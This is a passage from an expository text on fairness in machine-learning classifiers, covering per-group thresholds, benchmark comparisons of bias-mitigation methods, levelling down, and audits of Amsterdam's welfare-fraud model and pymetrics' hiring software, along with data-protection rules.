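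They chose a threshold for each group that equalized the true positive rates while keeping the total number selected the same. They set the thresholds on one period's data and tested them on a later period, as a real programme would have to. Before the adjustment, the true positive rate was at least 50% higher in one group than in the other, and up to 250% higher in El Salvador. The adjustment removed most of the disparity and changed the PPV by less than 1 percentage point in every problem.

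Scarcity helps to explain why. The Salvadoran model chose 10,000 students from about 300,000, of whom roughly 75,000 would drop out, so many different lists of 10,000 had about the same PPV. The lender would be in the same position if it had money for only 200 loans. It has 700 applicants who score 0.8, and could pick 118 from group 1 and 82 from group 2. Both true positive rates would be 16%, and the profit would be 100, the same as for any other 200 of the 700. Equal opportunity would not reduce profit until about 487 loans, when the lender would run out of group 2 applicants who score 0.8. A lender that can fund every profitable loan has no equally profitable set of loans to switch to.

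### When a constraint improves accuracy

If the training records are biased, a fairness constraint can make a classifier more accurate. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) studied records in which good cases from one group are missing or wrongly labelled as bad. They asked which constraints allow training to recover the classifier that is best on the true data.

The earlier example of managers' ratings shows how this can happen. Each group has 1,000 workers, half of them good. In each group, 500 workers look strong on paper and 400 of those are good, while 500 look weak and 100 of those are good. The best classifier picks the strong-looking workers and is right 80% of the time. But managers rate a random 40% of group 2's good workers as poor, so only 240 of that group's 500 strong-looking workers, less than half, have good ratings. A classifier trained on the ratings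 therefore matches them most often by rejecting everyone in group 2.

Equal opportunity rules out rejecting everyone in group 2 alone, because the classifier would then have to reject everyone in group 1 too. Picking the strong-looking workers in both groups satisfies the constraint, because it selects 80% of the workers with good ratings in each group (400 of 500 in group 1 and 240 of 300 in group 2).

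| Accuracy | Without the constraint | With equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| According to the ratings | 75% | 74% |
| In truth | 65% | 80% |

An employer who judged the constraint by the ratings would conclude that it had made the classifier slightly worse.

Blum and Stangl prove that equal opportunity recovers the best classifier whenever the biased group is small enough and that classifier is accurate enough. For example, it does so if the group makes up at most a third of the population and the best classifier is wrong less than a quarter of the time. This holds however many of the group's good cases are missing or mislabelled, provided some correctly labelled ones remain. Equalized odds fails when labels are wrong. In the example, the best classifier's false positive rate appears to be 20% in group 1 and 37% in group 2, so it would violate the constraint. Demographic parity fails when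 good cases are missing, since the best classifier then appears to select too few people from the group. Reweighting can correct either fault alone, but not always both together.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The true base rates must be equal, the best classifier must be equally accurate in both groups, and the faults in the records must fall at random among the group's good cases. The last condition fails if managers mark down people with career breaks. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any data distribution, provided that the best classifier is itself fair and is robust in a sense the paper defines. An employer cannot check such conditions from the ratings alone. Blum and Stangl suggest that equal base rates are realistic for some offences that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for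 at very different rates.

### Thresholds against the other methods

In the largest test so far, *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023), none of the 11,000 models trained had a better combination of accuracy and equal error rates than the most accurate model with a separate threshold for each group. This contradicts the common view that training under a constraint gives the best trade-off because the model learns to be accurate and fair at the same time. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) repeats that view.

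Cruz and Hardt argue that two mistakes had made thresholds look worse in earlier comparisons. One was that researchers usually set thresholds to equalize error rates exactly, while the competing methods left some gap. In the lending example, exact equalized odds gives a profit of 279. If true and false positive rates may each differ by up to 5 points, the best thresholds give 301, and nobody in group 1 loses a loan. A rival method that left a 5-point gap and earned 295 would look better than the exact thresholds, but it is worse than the best thresholds with the same gap. Cruz and Hardt therefore wrote a linear program that finds the best thresholds for any permitted gap.

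The other mistake was to compare methods that started from different models. If a constrained neural network beats a logistic regression with adjusted thresholds, the reason may be that neural networks predict that outcome better. To separate the effect of the model from that of the fairness method, Cruz and Hardt introduced "unprocessing", which keeps the scores of a model trained for fairness and chooses the thresholds for each group that give the highest accuracy with no fairness constraint. The resulting accuracy shows how good the scores are.

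They compared 20 pairings of method and learner. The learners were gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression, each on its own and combined with fairness methods where the software allowed. The five fairness methods were Zemel and colleagues' learned representations, a method that removes correlations between the features and the group, exponentiated gradient, its grid-search version and FairGBM. For each prediction task, they:

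1. trained 50 models for each pairing with randomly chosen settings, making 1,000 in total
2. unprocessed all 1,000 and picked the one with the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness
3. found the best group thresholds for that one model at each permitted gap, in steps of 1 percentage point
4. compared the results with all 1,000 original models on data not used in the earlier steps

Five tasks used American census survey data to predict income, commuting time, public health insurance, moving house and employment. Each had between 0.6 and 2.3 million records. Cruz and Hardt ran each task twice, once with four racial groups and once with the two largest. An eleventh test used a medical survey with about 49,000 records.

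In all 11 tests, the most accurate model, with thresholds applied, matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness, within statistical error. On the income task, finding the thresholds added little to the time needed to train an ordinary boosted model, while exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long as that training.

On three of the five census tasks with four groups, however, the most accurate model after Cruz and Hardt reset the thresholds was a boosted model that had used a fairness method. One possible reason they give is that these methods use much more computing power. The practical lesson is to get the best scores by any available method, then set the thresholds to meet the fairness criterion.

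This result agrees with Hardt and colleagues' proof that thresholding is optimal when the score is ideal. These datasets showed no cases like Woodworth and colleagues' counterexamples, in which the trained model discards information that a fair classifier needs. Cruz and Hardt think this is because boosted trees come close to the ideal score on tabular data.

The experiments did not cover images or text, and the only fairness criterion tested was equal error rates. The five fairness methods tested did not include adversarial debiasing or reweighing. Most importantly, separate thresholds require the decision maker to know and use each person's group. Where the law forbids this, the results show how much accuracy or fairness is lost, but not which of the remaining methods is best.

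### Whether other tests agree

Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, reached a similar conclusion using the four policy problems above. Only methods that set a separate threshold for each group consistently removed the gaps in true positive rates, without a noticeable loss of PPV. Deleting the protected attribute helped somewhat in two problems, made no difference in San Jose and slightly widened the gap in Johnson County. Six ways of resampling the training data gave inconsistent results. Choosing a different model for each group did no better than adjusting the thresholds of one model.

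Zafar and colleagues' training constraint narrowed the gaps slightly in three problems and widened the gap in the fourth. Lamba and colleagues point out that the comparison was unfavourable to the constraint, because it equalizes error rates at the model's own decision boundary, and these programmes had to move that boundary afterwards to select a fixed number of cases. The same three researchers carried out this study and Rodolfa and colleagues' study, so the two sets of results are not independent.

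Recent benchmarks partly support using thresholds. *Where to Intervene?* tested methods on private synthetic data and found that those applied during training kept most of the predictive performance but narrowed the gaps less than changing the data or the outputs did. Exponentiated gradient was the only training method that improved fairness consistently, and grid search was unreliable.

When d'Alosio and colleagues compared their own method with existing ones, the ranking depended on the criterion. Reweighing with logistic regression most often gave the best combinations of accuracy and equal selection rates. Adjusting a random forest's outputs worked best for the average gap in true and false positive rates. No method clearly won for equal opportunity. These differences are roughly what each method's aim would predict, and they make a method's rank on one criterion weak evidence of its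 rank on another.

The datasets are also a reason for caution. The Adult census dataset, the most common benchmark, dates from 1994. The German credit dataset has only 1,000 records, from 1973 to 1975, and Cruz and Hardt note that encoding errors make it impossible to recover people's sex accurately. They also refused to use the COMPAS data because of problems in how it was collected. Yet d'Alosio and colleagues used all three datasets in 2026, including German credit with sex as the protected attribute.

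Small datasets also make rankings of the methods unstable. When a model is tested on 300 people, half from each group, chance alone typically shifts the measured gap in selection rates by more than 5 percentage points. Many published differences between methods are smaller than that. Cruz and Hardt's census tasks largely avoid this problem, which is a good reason to give their results more weight.

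### Searching among equally accurate models

A decision maker that cannot use separate thresholds can still choose between models. Two models with the same accuracy can make mistakes about different people. If each is 71% accurate, they may disagree about as many as 58% of applicants, so their gaps between groups can differ considerably.

The lender can choose between equally accurate thresholds without knowing anyone's group. A single threshold of 0.4 is exactly as accurate as one of 0.6, because the two differ only in the decisions about people who score 0.5.

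| Single threshold | Accuracy | Gap in TPR | Impact ratio | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 71.0% | 28.8 points | 0.40 | 350 |
| 0.4 | 71.0% | 17.6 points | 0.63 | 200 |

American lawyers call a policy like the second a "less discriminatory alternative." The third step of a disparate impact case depends on whether an equally effective one exists. The last column shows that equally accurate policies can differ in effectiveness. Anyone relying on the lower threshold would have to argue that the lost profit doesn't matter.

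Real models offer many more choices. In Cruz and Hardt's tests, models with similar accuracy often had very different gaps in error rates between groups. Developers routinely try many settings and keep the most accurate model, so recording these gaps as well adds little work. They use people's group membership only to compare models, and the chosen model need not take it as an input.

Researchers agree less on how much a search can achieve. d'Alosio and colleagues' random forest method also switches some people's recorded groups. It produced significantly smaller gaps in selection rates than simpler baselines in 85% of comparisons and was significantly more accurate in 59%.

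Lamba and colleagues had much less success when they chose only among models they had already trained. For the school projects, they could remove the gap only by losing nearly half of the model's PPV. In Johnson County, the favoured group's true positive rate was still 27% higher than the other's after a large loss of PPV, and in San Jose this method did not reduce the gap. They caution that a different set of models might have done better.

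Searching for a model with a smaller gap is worthwhile because it takes little effort and may narrow the gap without lowering accuracy, but a developer should not expect it to close a large gap. The smallest gap among 1,000 models is partly due to luck, so the developer should choose the model on one set of records and measure its gap on a separate set.

### Who bears the loss

A gap in rates can close because the worse-served group gains or because the better-served group loses. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call a loss "levelling down" when it only makes the rates equal, without helping anyone else.

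Their example is a system that predicts lung cancer but misses more cases among black patients than among white patients. The developers can first flag more black patients whose results are uncertain, which finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. If a gap remains when further false alarms would be unacceptable, the developers can still close it by flagging fewer white patients. This leaves more white patients undiagnosed without helping any black patients.

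Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that ordinary practice leads developers to lower one group's rate unintentionally. A criterion such as equal opportunity requires equal rates but does not specify how high they should be. Developers usually accept whatever rates the most accurate solution produces. Changing uncertain decisions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have such decisions, so the most accurate solution tends to raise one group's rate and lower the other's.

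The lender's best solution under equal opportunity depends on how much it loses on each default. With a loss of 1.5, that solution took no loans away from group 1. If the loss were 2, then without any fairness rule the lender would still accept everyone who scores 0.8 and no one else, for a profit of 280. Under equal opportunity, each extra point of shared true positive rate above 39.0% would earn 2.95 in group 1 and lose 4.10 in group 2. The lender would therefore keep both rates at 39.0% by refusing 212 of group 1's 500 top applicants. About 170 of those refused would have repaid, and nobody in group 2 would gain a loan. The best solution changes when the loss per default is about 1.8.

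The evidence from real data is mixed. In Diana and colleagues' test on the COMPAS data, the method that equalized error rates produced more errors for every group than the minimax method did. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier studies of images and text. In one, by Zietlow and colleagues, fairness methods for images reduced performance for every group, most of all for the best-served. In the other, by Maheshwari and colleagues, performance fell for the best-off group and did not improve for the worst-off group.

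Chen and colleagues then tested eight methods on tabular data, in 32 tasks with a single protected attribute. Across the 256 combinations, the selection rate fell significantly for the favoured group in 52% and rose significantly for the disadvantaged group in 64%. It fell for the disadvantaged group in only 3%. The average changes for three of the methods, in percentage points, were:

| | Adversarial debiasing | Reweighing | Adjusting outputs for equalized odds |
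|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, favoured group | −2.6 | −4.3 | −2.4 |
| Selection rate, disadvantaged group | +0.6 | +3.6 | +4.4 |
| TPR, favoured group | −4.9 | −5.8 | −4.3 |
| TPR, disadvantaged group | +4.3 | +5.5 | +2.5 |
| FPR, disadvantaged group | +0.6 | +3.8 | +5.7 |

Adjusting outputs raised the disadvantaged group's false positive rate by more than twice as much as its true positive rate. If the classifier were approving loans, many of the additional borrowers would default.

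Chen and colleagues conclude that methods for tabular data are "zero-sum" and do not level down, partly because they define levelling down more narrowly than Mittelstadt and colleagues do. They count a loss as levelling down only if the disadvantaged group gains nothing, while Mittelstadt and colleagues include any loss that the other group's gain did not require. When Chen and colleagues applied the best of the eight methods to the disadvantaged group alone, that group still gained, the favoured group lost nothing, and overall accuracy was about the same. The share of people selected rose by only 1 percentage point on average. On Mittelstadt and colleagues' definition, much of the favoured group's loss when the methods were applied to both groups was therefore levelling down.

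*Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes levelling down from losses that are unavoidable because resources are limited. If the lender can make only 200 loans and picks at random among the top applicants, about 143 go to group 1. Equal opportunity reduces that to 118 because the other 25 loans go to group 2.

Levelling down can also affect a system already in use. In 2022 Meta agreed with the US Justice Department to make the audience for each housing advert resemble the group of people eligible to see it. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that, under the agreement, a smaller gap would count as success even if fewer people in every group saw the advert. They ran pairs of identical adverts with and without Meta's new system. The system narrowed the gaps, but the same budget reached fewer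 people. Dividing the advertiser's budget instead reached more people in all groups than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. Ad delivery involves repeated decisions about the same people, so the details do not apply to one-shot classifiers, but a target that measures only the gap has the same weakness in both settings.

One can defend levelling down as a penalty on the lender. Hardt and colleagues want a lender to lose money until it predicts well for every group, and letting the lender serve group 1 as before would weaken that incentive. But the penalty also falls on the 170 people who would have repaid, and they cannot collect better data. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that levelling down can stigmatise the group it was meant to help. They conclude that it is rarely justifiable in practice, particularly in medicine, where an accurate diagnosis is valuable in itself.

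The proposed alternative to equal rates is a minimum rate for every group. Suppose the lender must give loans to at least 60% of the people in each group who would repay, and a default costs 2. Group 1 is already at 67.8%, so nothing changes there. In group 2, the lender has to accept 172 of the 300 middle applicants. Its profit is 194, almost the same as the 195 it would earn by levelling down. But 172 more people get loans, although half of them default, whereas levelling down would reduce the number of loans by 212. The two groups' rates still differ by 7.8 points.

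*OxonFair* (2024) describes a software toolkit that can maximize accuracy while keeping every group's true positive rate above a chosen level, such as 70% in a test on images of skin conditions. The toolkit can also combine a minimum rate with a limit on the gap between groups.

Setting a minimum still requires choosing which quantity it applies to and how high it should be. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that "levelling up" does not specify which quantity should have a minimum, just as "equality" does not specify what should be equal. The lender's original policy would already meet a minimum of 39%, while a minimum of 90% would require the lender to accept hundreds of applicants in both groups who are as likely to default as to repay.

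## What happened when balanced classifiers were put to use

Most tests of balanced classifiers so far have used stored records. A classifier that meets a fairness criterion on those records may fail it on the people it later judges, and there is little evidence about how often this happens. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that researchers have evaluated few of the systems that public bodies actually run. Outsiders have obtained detailed results for two systems whose developers had tried to balance them before use. One screened welfare applications in Amsterdam, and the other was pymetrics' software for screening job applicants. Both developers shared their data willingly, so they were probably more careful about fairness than most.

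### Amsterdam's first model

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a classifier to select which welfare applications needed investigation. Caseworkers had made that choice until then. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced, and they find no wrongdoing in more than half of cases, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases.

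The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 features, including assets and earlier benefits but not gender, nationality or age, and flagged every application that scored above 0.56. As in criminal justice, a positive prediction burdens the applicant, and a false positive is a person flagged without good reason.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first model:

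| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive rate: wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate: wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |

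Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three of the measures, but flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. These figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones needed investigating. A difference in base rates also produced this split in the COMPAS dispute.

The city chose to equalize the false positive share, which is cost parity with a cost only for false positives. It wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly, and it rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the model's efficiency. The false positive share is also practical to measure, because it requires checking only the people the model flags.

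However, the measure divides the number of false positives by everyone in the group, including people whose applications did need investigating. The base rates were 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants, so even with equal false positive shares, a non-Dutch applicant whose application didn't need investigating would be 31% more likely to be flagged than a Dutch applicant in the same position.

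### Closing the gap by reweighting

The city tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

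The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which few organisations do before they replace people with a model. These mistakes showed the opposite bias, falling more often on women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data by nationality, in the same directions as Kamiran and Calders' reweighing. It gave applications that needed investigating more weight if the applicant had a Western nationality and less if not, and did the reverse for applications that did not need investigating. Afterwards the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost the same.

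The city had corrected only for nationality, and men were still more likely to be wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined, also grew substantially. Ionescu and colleagues advise developers to compare each group's error rates before and after reweighting. The result for parents shows that this comparison should include groups the correction did not target.

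A council of benefit recipients and their advocates had advised the city in March 2022 to stop the experiment. Its members argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the city removed some variables, including age, but continued the experiment.

### The pilot in 2023

The city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system, said that the model treated groups more equally than current practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics. It also said that one employee would check each flag before a full investigation and another would make the final decision.

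In the pilot, the gaps reappeared in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte.

Accounts differ on how well the model otherwise performed. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly increased the number of investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, reports that the model appeared to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. During the pilot, the model replaced the caseworkers' initial screening, so the city could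 not compare the two on the same applications.

After stopping the pilot, the city went back to its caseworkers, who also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, according to the city's own analysis.

### What the pilot does not explain

A gap closed in testing and the opposite gap appeared in the pilot, but the data do not show why. The reweighted model had passed its test on nationality before the pilot, which is evidence against the reweighting having gone too far. The gap between men and women also reversed between that test and the pilot, although the city had not tried to correct it. The cause may therefore be who applied, how staff judged the flagged applications, or chance.

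Staff judgement is a plausible cause because the city admitted that labelling an application as worth investigating was partly subjective. If the people checking flags in the pilot applied a different standard from those in the earlier test, the false positive shares could change without any change to the model.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations partly to the training data, in which more than half of the cases needed investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. The model's scores were therefore too high for ordinary applicants, and a higher threshold could have reduced the flags. Lighthouse Reports finds the reversal of the gaps harder to explain.

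The figures are also uncertain. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them totals. It could not reproduce its original split of the data into training and test sets. Some results for the reweighted model differed from those in the city's bias report but led to the same conclusions.

### Pymetrics and 1,746 jobs

Pymetrics built hiring models from online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, it trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in a role from random people in its database. Pymetrics recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, and employers probably rejected most of the others without further review.

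The company aimed to remove bias from each model before use. It funded outside researchers, who inspected seven models and found that the models' training included a constraint against adverse impact.

Bommasani and colleagues obtained the results of 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, made between December 2018 and December 2022. They measured adverse impact with the four-fifths rule and a statistical significance test, first for all applications together and then for each position.

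| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Positions tested | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 47 | 82 | 6 | 4 |

The pooled selection rate for Black applicants is 0.90 times the rate for white applicants, well above four-fifths. But 10.62% of the positions tested for Black applicants showed adverse impact on them. These positions received 25.87% of Black applicants' applications (39,986). If Black applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have received a recommendation. The shortfall for Asian applicants was 29,320 applications.

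Testing hundreds of positions produces some statistically significant gaps by chance. The researchers therefore used a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%, or about four of the 82. Without it, 136 positions would have counted as having adverse impact on Black applicants.

The study shows that the company's efforts did not prevent adverse impact in many of the jobs. It does not establish that any employer broke the law, because the researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs and could not tell whether an equally useful model with less adverse impact was available. They also had no record of each model's results before use, so they could not tell whether a particular model passed its test and later failed.

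Harver, which acquired Pymetrics in 2022, did not respond to a request for comment, according to *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Harver's undated *Summary of Bias Audit Results* reports that an audit by BABL AI for New York City's law on hiring software found nearly equal chances of advancing across sexes and racial groups. Pymetrics' own earlier analysis also found no gap large enough to raise legal concern. Both findings could be correct for data pooled across jobs even if there are gaps in individual jobs.

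### When base rates change

A classifier's results can change simply because it is used on different people. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, examine what happens to each criterion when groups' base rates, P(Y = 1 | A), change. They assume that within each group, the distribution of features among people with the same outcome, P(X | Y, A), stays fixed.

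Under this assumption, each group's TPR and FPR stay the same, so a classifier that satisfied equalized odds in testing still satisfies it in use. Selection rates and PPVs also depend on the base rate p, so they can change.

Suppose our lender uses its best rule under equalized odds, and a local recession then cuts group 2's base rate from 41% to 31%.

| Group 2 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 60.7% | 60.7% |
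| FPR | 21.8% | 21.8% |
| Selection rate | 37.8% | 33.9% |
| False positive share | 12.9% | 15.1% |
| PPV | 65.9% | 55.5% |

If the lender had instead chosen demographic parity, group 2's selection rate would have fallen from 50% to 45.7% while group 1's stayed at 50%. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a classifier better than chance can keep selection rates equal only if the change in a group's base rate, multiplied by that group's TPR − FPR, is the same for every group.

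Amsterdam's criterion is also vulnerable to changes in base rates, because the false positive share is (1 − p) × FPR. But such changes would not easily explain the reversal in the pilot. Suppose the reweighted model had equal false positive shares for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants at base rates of 47% and 60%. If both base rates then fell to 10%, the false positive share would be multiplied by 1.70 for Dutch applicants and by 2.23 for non-Dutch applicants. Non-Dutch applicants would then be wrongly flagged more often, which is the opposite of what happened. If the base rate were 10% among Dutch applicants, it would have to be above about 32% among non-Dutch applicants to produce the reversal.

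The assumption of fixed features often fails. In a recession, people who would still repay may miss a payment on another debt, so their scores fall and the TPR changes. The assumption also failed in the earlier example, where 400 more people from group 2 applied with scores of 0.8 and raised that group's TPR. Asiaee and Aryan tested their result on data they had generated or resampled to satisfy the assumption, so the tests confirm the formulas but don't show that the assumption holds when real populations change.

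When the assumption does hold, a developer can correct the scores without waiting for new outcomes. Asiaee and Aryan's method has three steps:

1. Estimate each group's new base rate from the scores of new applicants.
2. Multiply the odds implied by each score by the new odds of the group's base rate, divided by the old odds.
3. Choose new thresholds that equalize selection rates.

After the recession, the correction would lower the lender's scores in group 2 from 0.5 to 0.39 and from 0.8 to 0.72. The same formula shows how misleading Smart Check's scores could have been. If half of the training cases needed investigating but only 7% of real applications did, an application with a score of 0.56 would have about a 9% chance of needing investigation.

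In one test, the gap in selection rates was 10.6 percentage points without adjustment and 2.0 points with the full method. Resetting the thresholds without correcting the scores reduced the gap to 2.3 points, so most of the reduction came from the thresholds. Equalizing selection rates also raised the violation of equalized odds from about 3 points to 15.

### Pooling separate decisions

Pymetrics' figures show how an average over many jobs can pass a test that individual jobs fail. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the study's authors, gives a hypothetical example of software that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse work but rarely for finance. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white applicants apply for each job, and the software recommends half of the white applicants for both. If it recommends 70% of Black applicants for the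 warehouse and 30% for finance, both races have a pooled selection rate of 50%, but the impact ratio for finance is 0.6.

Such cancelling is probably only part of the explanation in the pymetrics data, because just four positions showed adverse impact on white applicants. A pooled average can also hide large gaps by combining them with many smaller ones in the same direction.

Employers make separate hiring decisions for separate jobs, so fair treatment by one employer does not make up for unfair rejection by another. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend measuring adverse impact for each position. By contrast, the example audit in New York City's guidance on its hiring-software law appears to merge a vendor's data across employers and jobs.

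Employers who bought the software may have relied on such audits. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that buyers tend to take an audit's finding at face value. A buyer can ask for results on its own positions if enough people have applied.

Testing each position separately still doesn't show what happens to someone who applies to several. Pymetrics stored game results for up to 330 days and reused them, so applicants often received similar judgements from different employers. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendations, more than independent decisions would produce.

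### How much a small sample can show

Separate measurement leaves fewer people in each comparison, and a gap measured on few people may be largely due to chance. If two groups have selection rates s₁ and s₂ and sizes n₁ and n₂, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the gap is:

(s₁ − s₂) ± 1.96 × √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/n₁ + s₂(1 − s₂)/n₂ ]

Over many repeated measurements, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true gap. The formula also works for false positive shares, TPRs and FPRs, where n is the number of people in each rate's denominator.

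Suppose a job has 40 Black applicants, of whom the model recommends 45%, and 400 white applicants, of whom it recommends 58%. The impact ratio is 0.78, which fails the four-fifths rule, but the 95% confidence interval for the 13-point gap runs from −3 to 29 points. With ten times as many applicants in each group, it would run from 8 to 18. The figure of 10.62% of positions with adverse impact may be an underestimate, because similar gaps in positions with few applicants would not be statistically significant.

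The same calculation shows how uncertain Amsterdam's 22% difference between women and men could be. Suppose the pilot had 800 women and 800 men:

| Wrongly flagged men | Wrongly flagged women | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0% | 12.2% | 2.2 points | −0.9 to 5.3 |
| 25.0% | 30.5% | 5.5 points | 1.1 to 9.9 |

These rates are invented. In both rows women are 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but the difference could easily be chance in the first row and probably is not in the second. Saying that one group is "22% more likely" to suffer an error is therefore hard to interpret without the rates and the group sizes.

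Groups may be treated unequally even when the interval includes zero. The data in the first row, for example, are compatible with a gap of 5 points against women. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, Groot Wassink stopped the project because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination with certainty. If 10% of each group were wrongly flagged, measuring the gap to within 1 percentage point would take about 6,900 people in each group, so a pilot of 1,600 applications could not have provided that certainty, however fair the model was.

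A city could avoid this problem by deciding before a pilot how large a gap it would tolerate and how many applications it needs to measure a gap that small. It could also run the model without acting on its flags until it had enough data, as Amsterdam did in its earlier test.

### When nobody knows the group

Measuring a gap between groups requires knowing who belongs to each group. In the pymetrics data, race was missing for about 60% of applicants, partly because employers could choose not to let the company collect it. The researchers tested a position for adverse impact only if at least 30 applicants had reported their race. They expect they undercounted both the positions with adverse impact and the people affected.

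Missing data can also distort the rates if people who report their race differ from those who do not. Suppose 40% of a group report it, and the model recommends 52.5% of those who do. The rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 21%, if the model recommends none of the others, to 81%, if it recommends all of them. The error is probably much smaller than this range allows, but a confidence interval does not account for it, and collecting more records with the same gaps would not reduce it.

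Outcomes can also be missing for applicants who are screened out. HR Dive reports that Bana advises employers to let a random subset of applicants past the screening stage and see how they fare. This addresses the selective labels problem, as does lending to a random sample of applicants.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also restricts what a developer may collect. It prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. Sex, age and nationality are not on this list, so a city can compare applicants by nationality under the GDPR's ordinary rules but needs an exception to compare them by ethnic origin.

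Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, provides an exception for detecting and correcting bias. It applies to providers of high-risk systems, a category that includes most software for screening job applicants and for assessing eligibility for public benefits. Processing must be strictly necessary, and the provider must:

- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough
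- use strong security, such as replacing names with codes, and limit reuse of the data
- restrict and document access, and not pass the data to other parties
- delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends
- record why it needed the data

Under the 2024 text, the rules for high-risk systems would begin to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those rules and extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. Anyone who wants to rely on the exception should check which version is in force.

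The exception covers finding and correcting bias, so it does not clearly permit a lender or employer to use a person's ethnic origin when deciding that person's case, as separate thresholds would require. It also does not oblige applicants to reveal theirs. A company with pymetrics' response rate could lawfully analyse the answers it had, but it would still not know the ethnic origin of most of its applicants.
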